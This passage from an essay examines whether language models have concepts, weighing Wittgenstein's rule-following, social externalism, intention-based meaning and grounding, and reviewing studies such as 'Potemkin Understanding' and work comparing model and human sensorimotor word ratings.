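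No two rows are the same, so a learner who knows the six rules and the correct labels for these devices can work out which rule applies and then classify the other ten combinations. But a system could apply "trigger and charge" perfectly to all sixteen combinations and still be unable to work out another rule from examples, though it might adopt one that somebody states. A system that can work out rules from examples might still choose uninformative examples when left to itself, or forget the rule by the next day.

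A classifier with fixed weights may therefore match the girl at recognising leaves without being able to learn a new word from three examples, as she did in the park. Some networks can learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, so a researcher has to test this ability separately from recognition.

Wu deliberately leaves open which of these abilities a system needs in order to have a concept. Separating them is still useful because it keeps us from requiring too much. Most people who have the concept of a leaf learned the word from others and never discovered what botanists count as a leaf. If having the concept required that discovery, almost nobody would have it.

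### Models that define a word and misapply it

Examiners often ask a student to define a term and assume that a good answer shows understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models. In a simplified version of their argument, people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others think any three lines will do. An examiner can catch both groups by asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku.

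But a model might count any three lines with 17 syllables as a haiku. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, but wrongly accept a poem with lines of 6, 5 and 6 syllables. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages. A system has this kind of understanding if it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong.

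The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

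Models that had defined a concept correctly failed about 40 per cent of both the production and the editing tasks. They got about 27 or 28 per cent of the classification answers wrong. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing, which gets half the answers wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

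The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini in less than 2 per cent.

The argument depends on people differing from models, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. They rely on examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyming case is fairly convincing. But some adults who could state what an even number is still classed 798 as odd, so people can also define a word correctly and then misapply it. People may do so less often or more predictably than models, but only a comparison on the same tasks could establish that. Some of the classification errors may also be disputable, since experts had to judge whether Reddit posts showed a psychological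 bias.

The results are good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding in those seven models. But newer models have replaced them, so the figures don't show how often 2026 models make such mistakes.

### Correction and shared practice

A person who calls a feather a leaf has made a mistake, however sure she feels. Many philosophers think a concept must allow for such mistakes, and that whether a use is correct can't depend only on what seems right to the person using it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss two accounts of where the standard of correctness comes from, and they think language models plausibly satisfy both.

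The first account requires only that people can judge the system's uses as right or wrong. People judge language models this way, but they judge thermometers this way too, so the requirement seems too weak.

A more demanding test is whether the system responds to correction as the girl does. When her father corrects her about the feather, she takes the word back, and the next day she doesn't call a different feather a leaf. If her cousin insists that a ginkgo leaf isn't a leaf, she should disagree. A tester could give a model both good and bad corrections and then try it on new cases. A model fails if it accepts every correction or never changes its answer.

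It also matters how long a correction lasts. Lin explains that a model's weights stay fixed after training, although a product may store information separately. A correction can therefore affect the rest of a conversation and be lost by the next. But if a person with severe amnesia forgot a correction overnight, we wouldn't conclude that she has no concept of a leaf, so requiring lasting change may be too strict.

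On the other account, an internal state represents leaves if it has the function of representing them, and it gets this function from a history of selection. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training is a history of this kind. (On this view the past matters a great deal, whereas Wittgenstein thought the history of teaching dropped out.)

Training selects whatever reduces errors on the training data. If somebody labelled a thousand feathers "leaf", a state that responded to feathers would be doing what training had selected it to do. We would still say the network was wrong about feathers, because we judge it by how English speakers use "leaf".

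In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein connects this kind of standard with customs. He imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and sincerely thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers are consistent with his new ones, and a formula in his mind would settle the matter no better than the drawing of the cube did. Wittgenstein says that following a rule is a practice, and a person can think he is following a rule when he isn't. The pupil is wrong because he has departed from the established way of adding 2.

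In 1982 Kripke interpreted Wittgenstein as saying that we can speak of someone following a rule only if we think of him as a member of a community that checks what he does. Baker and Hacker disagreed. They thought that a practice requires regular use and a standard of correctness, but that a castaway could maintain both alone. On either interpretation, following a rule requires more than a mechanism with regular outputs.

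It is debatable whether language models take part in our practice with words. They learn from an enormous record of that practice, and people correct them during and after training. They also explain words to people and correct people's mistakes. A follower of Wittgenstein could say that this is enough to count as taking part.

A sceptic could say that people do all the checking and the model is only what they check, like a calculator in a shop. If the bill is wrong, the customer complains to the shopkeeper, not the calculator. A language model also doesn't rake leaves or slip on them, and Wittgenstein thought using words was closely connected with such activities. But in his example of the builders, the assistant takes part in a simple language by fetching stones, and some systems built on language models do comparable work, such as booking tickets. So the sceptic needs to explain which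 further activities are necessary and why.

### Intentions and borrowed concepts

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, even when a model uses every word as English speakers do. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, or defers to someone who has them.
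2. Language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in the window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners understood something else.

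They extend this to all words. A community's conventions limit what a word can mean, but the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise partly by arguing that models learn only from text, and so have no information about the things words refer to. This doesn't apply to models that also learn from images, such as those Savietto and colleagues studied. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models lack the necessary attitudes because of how they process information, and this argument could still apply to such models.

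Wittgenstein says in the *Investigations* that an intention is embedded in customs and institutions, so nobody could intend to play chess if the game didn't exist. On this view, we can't decide whether a system has intentions without considering the practice it belongs to.

A researcher could also look for something inside the model that plays the role of Sita's intention. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", and changing one activation changes whether it goes on to mention wings or wickets. Then something in the model distinguishes the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this only causes the later words and is not an intention, but they would need to say what an intention has that it lacks.

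Their conclusion is about a model's outputs, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that models lack concepts. A dog might have concepts without producing any sentences. They also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes.

Another objection is that a model can borrow the meanings of its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Sita can do this. If she overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, she can repeat it without knowing which kind of bat the person meant. But they think such cases are rare, and what Sita says still depends on the original speaker's intention.

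In *Sharing our concepts with machines*, written when GPT-3 was fairly new, the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives borrowing a larger role. He relies on *social externalism*, a view that the philosopher Tyler Burge illustrated with a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, so he must already have shared the concept with doctors and others who knew more, although he understood it incompletely.

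Butlin thinks a chatbot without senses could share people's concepts in a similar way, provided it performs tasks that concern the world outside language. A model that only predicts the next word would not qualify.

One objection is that this makes concepts depend too much on a system's job. It would be odd if a network that predicted words in a laboratory acquired the concept of a train just because someone then used it to book railway tickets. Butlin could answer that what a representation stands for depends on how a system uses it. A notch on a stick, for example, can start to represent a child's height when her parents use the stick to measure her. That seems reasonable, but then a researcher would have to examine the whole system and its tasks before deciding which concepts the network inside it has.

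### Connection to the things themselves

Some researchers think a system needs its own connection to the world through perception and action. *Language writ large* says language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words with the things they refer to. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that researchers still disagree about what role grounding plays in human understanding, so a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify a model of the mind.

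People blind from birth understand "sparkle" and "rainbow", so a person can have a concept without having perceived its instances. But blind people still perceive the world by touch and hearing, whereas a model trained only on text has no senses.

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) investigated what language alone can provide. They used 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales, including how good or bad the word's meaning is, how easy it is to imagine, and how much people experience the thing through sight or through actions of the feet and legs. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matching instructions, ran each model four times, and compared its average ratings with people's. The table gives some of the correlations.

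| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and ease of imagining (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and it improved most on the scales most closely connected with sight. Xu and colleagues think that the images helped, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that there is little public information about how else the two models differ. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with each other on sight, touch, taste and inner bodily sensations, but not on hearing or smell.

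The title of the published version states its main conclusion: *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the paper also covers Google's PaLM and Gemini. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note that people acquire concepts through their senses and movements, and also from language alone.

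These results don't establish a permanent limit on language models. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of sensory and motor experience. That training didn't give the models any senses, so at least part of the gap may have come from differences in how models and people use the rating scales. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on more than text can develop representations of objects that resemble people's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), however, argues that language models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people.

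Rating a word differently from the average person doesn't show that someone lacks the concept. A person born without a sense of smell may rate "rose" far below average for smell and still know what a rose is. For a model that accepts images, a better test of whether it connects words to things would be to show it an unfamiliar kind of leaf and ask both what it is and what will happen to it in a dry room. If the model identifies it as a leaf and predicts that it will wither, it is applying its written descriptions of leaves to the thing in the picture.
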